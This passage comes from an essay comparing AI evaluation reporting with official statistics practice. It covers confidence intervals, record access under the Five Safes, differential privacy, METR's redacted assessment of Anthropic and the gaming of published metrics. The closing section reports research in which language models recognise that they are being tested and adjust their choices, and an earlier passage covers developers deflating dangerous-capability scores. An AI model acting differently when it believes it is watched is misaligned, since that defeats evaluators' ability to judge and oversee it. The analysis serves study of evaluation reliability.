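STREAM has no line for corrections, which is a notable gap because a developer could earn full marks and later replace the published score without telling anyone. In other respects STREAM is more demanding than the European form. Under STREAM, a developer using a result to decide whether to release a product has to say which result would have changed its conclusion. Statistics Denmark doesn't make that kind of decision with the inflation rate, and it doesn't have to provide that information.

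### How large is the error?

If a model passes a share $p$ of $n$ independent test items, the standard error of that pass rate is

$$SE=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

A model that passes 80 of 100 questions has a standard error of 4 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way, from 72% to 88%. With 400 questions, the standard error would be 2 points. A reader who knows the score and the number of questions can calculate this interval, but the sample size is often missing. Across the 31 reporting formats in their database, Batzner and colleagues found it reported with the results only 30% of the time on average.

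The formula is too optimistic when test items are related. Survey statisticians have the same problem with neighbours. To save on travel, many agencies choose areas first and then households within them, a design that Eurostat found in 21 countries' labour force surveys. People in one area tend to have similar jobs, so ten households on one street provide less information than ten scattered across the country. With groups of $m$ items each, the standard error becomes approximately

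$$SE_{\text{grouped}}=SE\times\sqrt{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

where $\rho$ measures how alike the results within a group are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). Suppose a test has 300 questions, in 60 groups of five about the same laboratory procedure, and $\rho$ is 0.5. The square root is then $\sqrt{3}$, so a score of 80% has a standard error of 4 points instead of 2.3. The 300 questions are worth only 100 independent ones.

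Repeated attempts at the same question are also related items. If a model always passes half of 100 questions and always fails the rest, running the test ten times produces 1,000 results but no more information about how the model would do on new questions.

One of STREAM's model answers reports an invented score of 47.3%, with a 95% interval of 42.1% to 52.5%, based on ten full runs. Another example gives the same score a standard deviation of 8.2 points. Ten runs with that much variation would have a margin of $1.96\times8.2/\sqrt{10}$, or 5.1 points, which is almost exactly the margin in the model answer. The interval therefore seems to cover only the variation between repeat runs of the same questions. If the test had 48 questions, as in a third example, the margin for a fresh set of similar questions could be as wide as 14 points. McCaslin and colleagues leave the choice of measure to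 the evaluator, so either interval could earn full marks. Publishers should say which of the two they are giving.

A confidence interval doesn't account for a badly chosen set of questions. Test writers don't draw their questions at random from all the ways a model could be dangerous, just as Statistics Denmark doesn't draw products at random from all those on sale. The interval therefore needs a description of the likely biases beside it, like the one in the Danish file.

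### When nothing goes wrong

Safety tests often end without a single failure. The standard error formula then gives zero, as if the result were certain. A better question is how high the true failure rate could be without making such a clean result surprising. If the rate is $p$, the chance of no failures in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the upper limit at 95% confidence:

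$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

If a model completes 300 trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is 0.99%. A model that fails 1% of the time would still pass all 300 trials about 5% of the time, and it would produce about 10,000 failures in a million uses. To lower the limit to one in 100,000, the tester would need about 300,000 trials without a failure.

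Related trials weaken the result here too. If the 300 trials were ten rewordings each of 30 attacks, and the rewordings made no difference, they would count as only 30 independent trials. The upper limit would then be 9.5%, so "no failures" could be consistent with a failure rate of nearly one in ten. A publisher should give the number of trials, the number of distinct attacks and the upper limit next to the zero.

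### How many attempts?

In *Humanity's First Exam* (November 2026), Kelly and colleagues at Google tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, built from ones that some model had already got wrong. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. The same five averaged 86% when they had to be right across repeated tries and close variants of a question. Kelly and colleagues argue that ordinary benchmarks measure a model's best performance and hide its worst.

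A single-try score can't predict how much a model's score will drop when it has to answer each question correctly several times. Suppose a model averages 97% on single tries and must answer correctly five times out of five. If it has the same 3% chance of failing on every question, independently each time, its score falls to $0.97^5$, or 86%. If it always fails the same 3% of questions, its score stays at 97%. Readers could distinguish these cases from results for each question, but not from the headline score.

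For dangerous abilities, one success in several tries may be what matters. A model that succeeds on 3% of single attempts could succeed at least once in five attempts on anything from 3% to 14% of tasks, depending again on whether its successes fall on the same tasks. STREAM's examples include a table in which an invented model scores 52.6% as the average of five runs, and 63.7% when it has more time and the tester counts the best of five answers. Without the columns for the time limit and the method of counting, readers could not tell why the two scores differ by 11 points.

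## Who should see the underlying records, and how is confidentiality kept?

Record-level data from an AI evaluation include the results for each question and the transcripts of an agent's attempts. An outsider who has them can recompute a score, look for faulty questions and try another way of counting. Economists and epidemiologists ask statistical agencies for record-level data too, but the agencies have promised survey respondents that their answers will stay confidential. So they give different users different versions of the records.

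### Three levels of access

*Public files* are open to anyone. The US Census Bureau publishes individual answers from the American Community Survey, a yearly household survey, but only for about 1% of the population. It removes names and addresses, caps very high incomes, and gives locations only as areas of at least 100,000 people.

*Licensed files* contain more detail. The UK Data Service, which distributes most British social surveys to researchers, calls them safeguarded data. Users register, accept terms that forbid identifying anyone, and download the file to their own computers.

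*Secure research environments* hold the most sensitive records, such as tax data and full business surveys. Researchers work on the agency's computers, in a locked room or over a monitored connection, and can't copy anything out. The United States has more than 30 Federal Statistical Research Data Centers, mostly at universities. Britain's equivalents include the Secure Research Service at the Office for National Statistics.

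One survey can be available at all three levels. A student might need only the public file, while someone studying wages street by street would have to apply for the secure file.

### The Five Safes

Staff at the Office for National Statistics developed a checklist for these decisions in the early 2000s, and Desai, Ritchie and Welpton describe it in *Five Safes* (2016). It has five questions, which US and British secure environments answer in similar ways:

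| | Question | US research data centres | British secure environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects | Is this a proper use of the data? | Work on Census Bureau data must benefit the bureau's own programmes | A panel checks that the work serves the public good |
| People | Will the users keep the rules? | Background check and a lifelong oath; up to five years in prison and a $250,000 fine for disclosure | Training and a test; up to two years in prison for disclosure |
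| Settings | Can anyone take the data away? | Locked rooms or approved remote access | Locked rooms or approved remote access |
| Data | How easily could someone recognise a person in the file? | No names; only the files the project needs | No names; only the files the project needs |
| Outputs | Could the results identify someone? | Staff hide counts below 15 and round the rest | Staff normally want at least 10 people behind each figure |

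The five answers depend on one another. An agency cannot control who downloads a public file or where they use it, so the data must be safe enough for anyone to have. In a secure room, the data can be much more detailed because the other four controls are strict.

The output check comes last. A researcher who wants to take a table out of the centre submits it with the number of people each cell is based on. A trained member of staff (two at some centres) looks for cells with few people, values that belong to one person, and overlaps with tables already released. A maximum income will usually fail because it is one person's income. A regression coefficient based on 5,000 people will usually pass. Staff check only for risks to confidentiality, not whether the finding is interesting, correct or embarrassing.

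### How two harmless tables expose one person

Suppose an agency publishes a table showing that a country has 120 self-employed vets, with a combined income of £4,830,000. A second table leaves out an island region and shows 119 vets with a combined income of £4,768,000. Both tables would pass a rule that each published figure must cover at least 10 people. But anyone who subtracts one from the other learns that the island's only self-employed vet, whom the islanders can identify, earned £62,000.

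Statisticians call this *differencing*. Hiding the island's own row wouldn't help, because readers can work it out from the other two figures. Rounding helps only if it is coarse enough. Under their rules, the US centres round counts between 100 and 999 to the nearest 50, which would turn both 120 and 119 into 100. But they round most other estimates to four significant digits, which would leave both incomes unchanged. The checker would therefore have to refuse one of the tables or ask for a region with more vets.

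This kind of check gets harder with every release, because each new table has to be safe in combination with all the earlier ones. With billions of figures already published, people can't do the comparison by hand.

### Adding noise

*Differential privacy* protects each person mathematically, whatever else an attacker knows. In its simplest form, the agency adds a random number to each count before publishing it. The number comes from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero:

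$$f(x)=\frac{\varepsilon}{2}\,e^{-\varepsilon|x|}$$

The scale of the noise is $1/\varepsilon$, so a smaller $\varepsilon$ (epsilon) means more noise and more privacy. Adding or removing one person changes a count by at most 1, so with this noise no published value can be more than $e^{\varepsilon}$ times as likely with a given person in the data as without them.

With $\varepsilon=0.5$, the scale is 2. The published count is off by 2 on average and is within 6 of the truth 95% of the time. Someone who started with even odds that a particular vet was in the data could move to odds of at most $e^{0.5}$, or 1.65 to 1, a probability of 62%.

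In the example, the agency might publish 123 and 117 instead of 120 and 119. The true difference is 1, but the noise in the difference has a standard deviation of 4, so an attacker can't tell whether the island has a vet. Incomes need far more noise, because one rich vet could greatly change the total. If the agency caps each income at £200,000, the same epsilon requires a noise scale of £400,000, or about 8% of the total.

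An error of 6 barely matters in a count of 12,000 but could make a count of 5 useless. Noise also protects less when a query is repeated. If the agency answered the same query a hundred times with fresh noise, the average would be close to the true count. Epsilons therefore add up, so two counts that include the same person, each with an epsilon of 0.5, use 1.0 of what statisticians call the *privacy-loss budget*. An agency has to set a total and divide it among everything it publishes.

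### The dispute over the 2020 US census

To protect confidentiality in the 2010 census, the Census Bureau swapped some households with similar ones in other areas. It later tested this protection by attacking its own published tables. *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census* (Abowd et al., 2023) describes how 34 of the published sets of tables were used to rebuild individual records of location, sex, age, race and ethnicity. In 70% of census blocks, home to 97 million people, an attacker could verify that every rebuilt record was right. For the 2020 census, the bureau used differential privacy instead of swapping.

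In *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment* (2022), Ruggles and Van Riper objected to an earlier version of this evidence, comparing the bureau's experiment to a clinical trial without a control group. The bureau had reported that 46% of its rebuilt records matched a real person exactly. Ruggles and Van Riper invented residents at random and gave everyone on a block its most common race and ethnicity, and about 41% of these invented residents still matched a real person.

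This was a good objection, and the later work largely answers it. Abowd and colleagues looked at people whose race or ethnicity differed from the most common one on their block, so guessing the most common value would always be wrong for them. For 3.4 million such people, an attacker who already had names, addresses, ages and sexes could infer race and ethnicity with 95% accuracy. How much harm this would do is still debatable, since such an attacker would already know a lot about them.

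The other half of the dispute was about accuracy. Kenny and colleagues, in *The use of differential privacy for census data and its impact on redistricting* (2021), tested a trial release of the protected data and found that the noise made it impossible to draw electoral districts of equal population to the usual legal precision. They also found that the processing biased counts in some areas according to their racial and political make-up. They could still predict voters' race from names and addresses as accurately with the protected data as with the old tables. Defenders of the method reply that such predictions don't breach confidentiality, because they rely on general patterns and would work equally well for somebody who never answered the census.

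The bureau did change course on accuracy, raising the total epsilon from 12.2 in that trial to 19.61 in the August 2021 redistricting release. It kept each state's total population exact. It also warned that figures for single blocks could be odd, such as children living without adults, and advised users to combine blocks.

A privacy budget of 19.61 puts almost no formal limit on what an attacker could learn, because $e^{19.61}$ is about 330 million. The bureau responds that this is the worst case across a huge number of statistics, each of which uses a small part of the budget, and that its own attacks on the new system failed. Both points are fair, but they rest on experiments rather than on the theorem that made differential privacy attractive.

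The Census Bureau ran the 2010 census through its new system and published the results, so outsiders could back their objections with numbers. Agencies do similar parallel runs when they introduce a new questionnaire. The bureau also published its epsilon, the parameter that controls how much noise the system adds. Readers therefore know roughly how far a noisy table may be from the truth, but they can't tell how much they're missing when a paragraph is blacked out.

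### Three reasons to withhold AI records

AI developers withhold records for three quite different reasons, and each calls for its own remedy.

Protecting users' privacy is the confidentiality problem most like the one statistical agencies face. Conversations with a chatbot can include medical details, legal trouble and other people's secrets, and removing names doesn't protect a user who mentions being the only vet on an island. Disclosure control works reasonably well for these conversations. *Clio* (Tamkin and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool at Anthropic that sorts conversations into topics, summarises each topic without private details, and drops topics with too few users. Most tests of dangerous abilities have no users, though. The evaluator writes the task and the model generates the rest of the transcript, so privacy is seldom a good reason to withhold it.

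A developer's trade secrets include how much computing power it uses and how it trains its models. Statistical agencies know from business surveys that even an industry total can reveal a single firm's figures. If three firms have sales of £60 million, £38 million and £2 million, and an agency publishes the total of £100 million, the largest firm can subtract its own sales and conclude that the second largest has at most £40 million, which is within about 5% of the truth. US economic tables therefore print a "D" in place of totals that would reveal a company's figures. AI has so few leading developers that an industry average would often have the same flaw. But trade secrets become less sensitive over time, so delaying publication may be enough to protect them.

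Hazardous content, such as a working method for an attack, is dangerous no matter who owns it. Adding noise does not help, because a slightly wrong method may still work or be easy to fix, and delaying publication by a year may not make it safer. It is more sensible to show the content only to a small group of trusted readers. The STREAM standard allows for this by accepting a statement from an independent party who has seen the details.

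Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for not publishing everything about its safety work: some of the information could help malicious actors, and some is commercially sensitive. A reader who finds a gap in a document needs to know which reason applies. If the missing information is commercially sensitive, it's reasonable to ask when it will be published.

### METR's access to Anthropic

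METR has seen more of a developer's private records than most outsiders have. Anthropic shared both the redacted and unredacted drafts for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), and METR judged the redactions justified on balance. For its early 2026 review of the sabotage report on Opus 4.6, METR (2026) received five passages that were missing from the public version.

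METR had much deeper access from 12 August to 29 October 2026, when its staff worked at Anthropic to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's news report *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team was equivalent to two and a half full-time people and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free use of its models for the work, mostly for data analysis.

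The team saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, measurements from training, the computing power devoted to each area, and forecasts for a future model. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the team neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models themselves, and that Anthropic could decline individual requests.

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes six people with company equipment and workspace. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that they can publish their conclusions without a company veto. Anthropic can still require them to redact some sensitive findings. It also named two other evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture.

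Preparing records for outside reviewers can reveal problems even before the reviewers read them. The fourth security incident in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), for example, was discovered only because staff were preparing transcripts for METR.

To protect confidential information, METR sorts it into six levels of confidentiality and refers to unreleased models by animal codenames. It lets only the researchers on a particular evaluation see the model's transcripts, keeps a log of slips and near misses, and trains new staff with mock questioning. In the Five Safes framework, these are controls on people and settings, while the developer largely controls outputs.

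### The November assessment

METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. Its main conclusion was that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

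Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so, and whether any finding depended heavily on the redacted material. At the top of the page, METR wrote that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for the conclusions about risk. METR could share the conclusions themselves freely.

METR added a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. The table works like the "D" in a table of company sales, since readers learn that something exists and roughly what kind of thing it is. Some redactions were hard even to describe without giving away the secret. From Bot Mutiny's and Brinsa's accounts of the assessment, the division looks roughly like this:

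| Evidence METR saw | What readers got |
|---|---|
| Benchmark scores, including unreleased models | Growth at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Interviews and staff polls | Some remarks, and an average guess that the best internal model made staff about 12 times faster at their own work |
| Training compute | The conclusion that faster growth in compute didn't cause the acceleration |
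| Key intermediate measures | Withheld |
| Estimates of algorithmic progress (getting more from the same computing power) | Withheld |
| Details of bottlenecks and forecasts | Withheld |

The visible evidence supports the estimate of speed fairly well. The benchmark result of 1.9 is almost the same as METR's overall judgement of two. Other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, though, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. The claim about the cause is much harder to check. Benchmark scores show how quickly the models improved, but not whether AI, new staff or a good idea was responsible. METR weighed those explanations using some of the evidence that readers can't see.

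Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads METR as implying that the hidden case is stronger than the published one. That reading may be too confident, because METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers on both sides were uncertain about it.

One comparison between private and public texts has become public. In the public version of its August Risk Report, Anthropic described the speedup from AI as significant but less than twofold. According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below two, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low, and said that an overall speedup above two seemed plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97. The public wording was consistent with that number, but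 also with 1.3. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

The missing detail mattered for a safety judgement. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day and covering the August document, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. A reader with only the public wording would have had little reason to suspect that the threshold might have been crossed.

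Bot Mutiny reports another limit besides redaction. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached any conclusion about it. A dropped check leaves no visible gap in a report the way a redaction does, so readers know about this one only because METR mentioned it.

A committee of the British House of Commons then asked Anthropic about the redactions. In a letter of 4 December, White (2026), who heads the company's UK and Ireland business, refused to provide the unredacted assessment or the missing information. White said the material was highly commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster, and accepted that the refusal made METR's work hard for others to verify.

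The argument about accelerating others deserves some weight. If faster AI progress is dangerous, Anthropic would have a reason to withhold methods for speeding it up even if it had no interest in profit. But it also has a commercial reason to make the same redactions. Brinsa notes that METR recorded the acceleration argument without endorsing it. Mowshowitz accepts the redactions as a condition of getting the assessment at all, but wants Congress to obtain the full text.

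Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, made a broader objection some weeks earlier in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. Companies don't yet make standardised claims about loss of control that an auditor could verify or refute, and there are no settled methods for measuring the risk. When an accountant vouches for secret books, readers can look up the rules that were applied, but an evaluator who vouches for secret evidence about AI asks them to trust a judgement that other experts might not share. The field also can't develop better methods if few people see the evidence.

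### The October review

On 20 October, METR published a much smaller review, covering the misalignment section of the August Risk Report. Jurkovic and colleagues used only Anthropic's internal version of the document and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had engaged them under older terms, before it announced the new arrangements, and had the right to veto publication or redact any part, but did neither. After feedback from the company, the reviewers made small changes, including an improvement to their methodology, but did not change their conclusions.

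Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low. But they attributed the low risk mostly to the models' limited abilities, rather than to safeguards or alignment training, and they weren't confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. They called its document "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples withheld from the public version also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

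There may be good security reasons to withhold such examples, but leaving them out made the company look better than the full record did. The review itself was not redacted, but the examples were still missing. "No redactions were made" describes only the reviewer's text, and readers could easily think it covers the evidence too.

### How this differs from a research centre

METR's position resembles that of a researcher in a secure environment, who also sees private records and leaves with results that somebody else has checked. The terms differ most on projects and outputs:

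| | Secure research centre | METR at Anthropic, autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | Published criteria; anyone qualified can apply | Anthropic chooses its evaluators and can decline requests |
| People | Accredited by the data's guardian and liable under criminal law | METR staff under METR's rules and an agreement with the company |
| Settings | The agency's computers | The company's equipment and workspace |
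| Data | Stripped of names and limited to the project | Internal measurements, private documents and interviews |
| Outputs | Staff ask whether a result could identify a person or firm | Anthropic can redact non-public information; METR can disclose that it did |

A research centre's rules protect the people in the data. If an economist uses tax records to show that an official inflation figure is wrong, the output checker has no grounds to refuse the table as long as each cell covers enough people. The agency does have some influence earlier, when it approves projects. The Census Bureau requires projects to benefit its own programmes, which could, in principle, keep out an unwelcome question. But once a project is approved, checkers apply written, partly numerical rules that make no exception for embarrassing results.

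"Non-public information" is a far wider category, which includes every embarrassing fact that a company hasn't announced. Nothing in METR's statements suggests that Anthropic used its rights to hide such facts, and it let through an October review that was harsh about its evidence. Its stated purpose in November was to protect secrets that could help competitors. But outsiders have no rule like the minimum of 10 people for judging whether a particular redaction served that purpose, and the company being assessed decides what to redact.

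Pressure can also work without any redaction. In METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, the companies had no right to approve the final text. They could withdraw silently, however, and could redact or anonymise information about themselves. METR wrote that its need for good working relationships affected some of its decisions. It set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions, avoided inviting comparisons between the companies, and sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. This is unusually honest, and it describes a kind of filter that no redaction statement would reveal. (The wider doubts about evaluators' independence are a separate matter.)

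The easiest difference to fix would be the lack of a second outside reviewer. When an economist publishes a surprising result from a research centre, another economist can apply for the same files and rerun the analysis. Nobody outside Anthropic except METR can do that for the November assessment, and a parliamentary committee that asked was refused. A second accredited team that doesn't build competing models could check METR's reasoning without making any more confidential information public.

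Delaying publication would also help. The US government keeps individual census records closed for 72 years, then releases them with names included, because disclosure does less harm as time passes. AI trade secrets should lose their value far sooner. An estimate of algorithmic progress from October 2026 may be very valuable to a rival this winter but probably won't be in three years. Anthropic could set a date now for publishing the material it removed.

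## How are published metrics gamed, and what limits it?

Access to records matters most when someone has a reason to make a figure look better than it should. *Gaming* means improving a published figure without improving the thing it measures. Social scientists wrote about it long before anyone tested a language model.

The best-known law on the subject comes from the British economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". He was thinking of monetary policy, where the link between interest rates and the amount of money in the economy had looked stable until the authorities tried to use it. A year later, the American psychologist Donald Campbell argued that the more people use a social indicator, such as test scores, to make decisions, the more it attracts "corruption pressures"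 and the more likely it is to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor".

Goodhart's law needs no dishonesty, since a pattern can break simply because people start acting on it. Campbell also predicted harm to the activity itself, as when a school drops music to make time for the subjects in a league table. Both laws are compatible with at least three mechanisms:

- *Altering the record:* somebody changes, deletes or never enters data that would make the figure look bad.
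- *Choosing what is counted:* every record is true, but the publisher picks the cases, settings or definitions that give the best result.
- *Working to the test:* the records and the selection are honest, but whoever is under test has improved at what the test covers and at little else.

Outsiders with record-level data can often expose a convenient analytic choice by recalculating the metric with alternatives. But they can't see records missing from the file, and when a model's behavior is tailored to the test, the file contains no errors that would reveal it.

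### Crimes that never reached the file

England and Wales have two measures of crime. One is the number of offences that the police record. The other is the Crime Survey, in which interviewers ask people in a sample of households what happened to them in the past 12 months, whether or not they told the police. To compare the two, the Office for National Statistics takes offences that both cover and keeps only the survey incidents that respondents said the police knew about. It then calculates a ratio:

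$$D=\frac{\text{crimes the police recorded}}{\text{survey estimate of crimes the police knew about}}$$

If the police recorded crime perfectly and both sources covered the same crimes, $D$ would be 1. Its level is hard to interpret because the police count includes crimes against businesses, tourists and children, and the survey doesn't. A steady drift is more informative, since these differences in coverage should change slowly. $D$ fell gradually between the years ending March 2004 and March 2013, which suggests that the police were following the counting rules less and less.

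The gap became news in January 2013. *Q&A* (2013), by the British fact-checking organisation Full Fact, reports that police-recorded crime had fallen twice as much since 2006/07 as similar crimes measured by the survey. The statisticians found no change in the survey that could explain this. They listed five possible causes on the police side, including performance targets and the lack of regular independent checks since 2007, but couldn't say which was responsible.

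A year later, the UK Statistics Authority withdrew the National Statistics badge (now called accreditation) from the police figures. It set 16 requirements for getting the badge back, according to *Police recorded crime statistics for England and Wales* (Pullinger, 2015).

Meanwhile, the police inspectorate, HMIC, measured the problem directly for its report *Crime Recording* (2014). Inspectors checked whether the 43 police forces had recorded a sample of 6,880 crimes reported to them. The forces had recorded 81%. The missing 19% came to more than 800,000 crimes a year across the 43 forces. The missing share was 33% for violent offences and 26% for sexual offences. Inspectors also reviewed 3,246 decisions to cancel a recorded crime and found 664 of them wrong, including more than 200 that involved rape.

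The inspectors started from the reports rather than the police's own crime records. This mattered because 96% of crimes in the records they reviewed were classified correctly, so an audit of the records alone would have been reassuring.

HMIC found relatively little hard evidence of dishonest manipulation. It mainly blamed poor supervision and officers who didn't know the rules, although several forces accepted that pressure to perform had distorted recording in the past. According to WiredGov's *Why we can't rely on police recorded crime statistics* (2014), however, a committee of MPs took the view that numerical targets create perverse incentives to misrecord crime. Both accounts could be right, because an officer who is unsure whether an incident counts, and who knows that superiors want a lower total, can leave it out without thinking of it as fraud. If thousands of officers do the same,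 their errors all lower the recorded total.

When the police began recording more of the crimes reported to them, crime looked worse. The share of reported crimes that they record rose from 80.5% in 2014 to 94.8%, according to Jacques (2025), in *Improvements in how forces are recording crime, but too many left unrecorded*. That improvement alone would raise recorded crime by 18%. Recorded crime rose from 3.6 million in the year ending March 2015 to about 5.2 million in the year ending March 2026. The Office for National Statistics' *Crime in England and Wales* (2026) attributes much of the increase to better recording, and calls the police figures better indicators of police activity than of crime trends. The figures lost their accreditation 12 years ago and have not regained it.

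An AI developer that begins to search its logs properly should expect its incident count to rise. Readers who have no second measure to compare it with may well conclude that the developer's models have become more dangerous.

### The World Bank's three data points

The World Bank's *Doing Business* report ranked countries by how easy their regulations made it to run a firm, using indicators such as the time needed to start a company or comply with taxes. In *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020*, Machen, Jones and colleagues (2021), lawyers hired by the Bank, reconstructed how staff changed the results.

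In October 2017, the finished report for 2018 ranked China 85th, down from 78th the year before. China's score had improved, but the scores of countries ranked near it had improved more. Chinese officials had complained about the ranking, the Bank was negotiating with its members for more capital, and senior managers wanted to know how China could rank higher.

Staff calculated that adding Hong Kong's data would lift China to 70th, but the managers decided against this for political reasons. Somebody suggested using the better of Beijing's and Shanghai's results instead of a weighted average, but the same rule would have helped other countries too. So a small group looked for entries that could reasonably be questioned and changed with little effect on other countries. They changed three, on starting a business, getting credit and paying taxes. China's score rose by nearly one point, which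 moved it from 85th to 78th.

Adding Hong Kong or dropping the weaker city would have changed what was counted, whereas editing three finished entries altered the record itself. There was a reasonable argument for at least one of the edits, because experts disagreed about the Chinese law on credit. A member of the team's leadership told the investigators that this disagreement had made it an ideal entry to change. A rule against reopening approved data without a published reason would have done more here than a rule against false entries, which would have done little.

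Machen and colleagues found that Kristalina Georgieva, then the World Bank's chief executive, was directly involved. Niepelt reports in *World Bank Staff Boosted China and Saudi Arabia Rankings* that Georgieva disagreed "fundamentally" with the findings about her role. The investigators did not accuse Chinese officials of anything improper.

Staff also altered data for the 2020 edition to move Saudi Arabia past Jordan on the list of most improved countries. They gave Saudi Arabia an extra point for its treatment of debts and lowered the figure for the time its firms spent on a new sales tax.

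Some of the gaming took place outside the Bank. A commentary published by UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, describes governments that came to see a good ranking as an end in itself. The Bank had commissioned outside economists to review the method used in *Doing Business* (Alfaro, Auerbach and colleagues, 2021). *External review finds deeper rot in World Bank Doing Business rankings* reports that the panel had heard of several governments that pressured the local lawyers and accountants who supplied the answers. The panel also objected to the Bank selling countries advice on how to improve their ranking, calling this "an apparent conflict of interest" (quoted in BNN Bloomberg, 2021).

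The World Bank published corrections for the four affected countries (World Bank, 2020) and ended the report the following September (World Bank, 2021). The corrected figures are still available.

### Training on the test, or near it

Working to the test is especially easy for a language model, because it can memorise the answers. In a recent audit of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI found that every leading model it tried could reproduce parts of some solutions. This can happen without any developer intending it, because developers train their models on much of the public internet, which includes popular tests.

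Training on tasks similar to those in a test is harder to define and object to than training on the test itself. *How to game the METR plot*, a LessWrong post from late 2025, points out that the best models of that year had time horizons of one to four hours, and that METR had only 14 tasks of that length. Published descriptions gave the topic of each candidate task, and most of these tasks involved cybersecurity contests or machine learning. A developer could buy or generate similar exercises and train on them without seeing the test. Developers already train heavily on such material because customers pay for the resulting skills, so the time horizon may rise faster than ability in fields that get less attention.

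With so few tasks, a couple of results can move the estimate a long way. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on roughly 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours, but METR put its 50% horizon at 59 minutes. It failed all of the about six tasks lasting two to four hours, most of which were cybersecurity contests. The post suggests that Anthropic was cautious about teaching the model such skills. If so, a safety precaution in one field lowered a measure that many people read as general ability.

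A METR employee replied that the exponential trend doesn't depend on the curve METR fits, since other curves also produce it. The post's author largely accepted this and said the choice of topics was the more serious worry. Another METR researcher, who had worked on the original study, listed the small number and narrow range of tasks among their main reasons for caution.

METR can partly test for leaks because most of its tasks are private. In the version of the suite introduced in January 2026, 34 of the 228 tasks are public, and METR asks developers not to train on them. When METR recalculated each model's 50% horizon from the private tasks alone, the horizons generally changed by only 5–10%, in either direction. The exception was Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

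METR concluded that this result probably shows how much a handful of tasks can affect a horizon, although it looks as if the model had seen the answers. Nearly all of the difference came from RE-Bench, a set of five long tasks in AI research engineering. On four of them, Opus 4.6 succeeded in 86% to 100% of its attempts, compared with 0% to 50% for the earlier Opus 4.5. These tasks mostly involve optimising something, such as the speed of a program, and Opus 4.6 also did very well on other tests of that sort. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks.

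The comparison can't show whether leaked answers explain Opus 4.6's results, because all five RE-Bench tasks are public. Taking out the public tasks removes an entire type of work, so a model that is good at that work will look worse even if it never saw the answers. New private tasks of the same type and length would be a better check. If Opus 4.6 did equally well on those, leaked answers would be very unlikely to be the reason.

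However, the 80% horizons changed more than the 50% horizons, and for most recent models they fell when METR removed the public tasks. A leak could explain why most fell, rather than some rising and others falling, but so could chance. The models all take the same tasks, so if the public ones happen to suit recent models, removing them would lower many results even without a leak.

### The best of many tries

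A developer can also test several versions of a model and publish only the best score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) found that Meta privately tested 27 variants on Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes, before releasing Llama 4.

Chance alone can make this profitable. Suppose that 20 versions are equally good and would each get 80% of questions right in the long run. On a test of 100 questions, each score has a standard error of 4 points. If the errors are independent, the best of the 20 will score about 1.87 standard errors above the average:

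$$80+1.87\times4\approx87.5$$

The developer can then truthfully report 87.5%, but the same version's expected score on new questions would still be 80%. So a publisher that has chosen the highest-scoring version should retest it on new questions and publish that result, along with the number of versions it tried.

Test settings can also be gamed. Anyone free to choose the test software could raise LLaMA 65B's MMLU score by about 15 points without changing the model.

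On a test of dangerous abilities, a developer may prefer a low score. It could get one by reporting the version that did worst (about 72.5% in the example), allowing little time, or making little effort to draw out the model's abilities. Readers are used to looking for inflated scores and may not think to look for deflated ones.

### Models that recognise a test

The model itself can distort the figure without help from the developer's staff. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, asked models to judge whether transcripts came from tests or from real use. Given one of each, the best model would rate the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human baseline. Models have become far more capable since then. In Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2, as cheema reported, 43% of transcripts contained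 internal evidence that awareness of the test had affected a choice.

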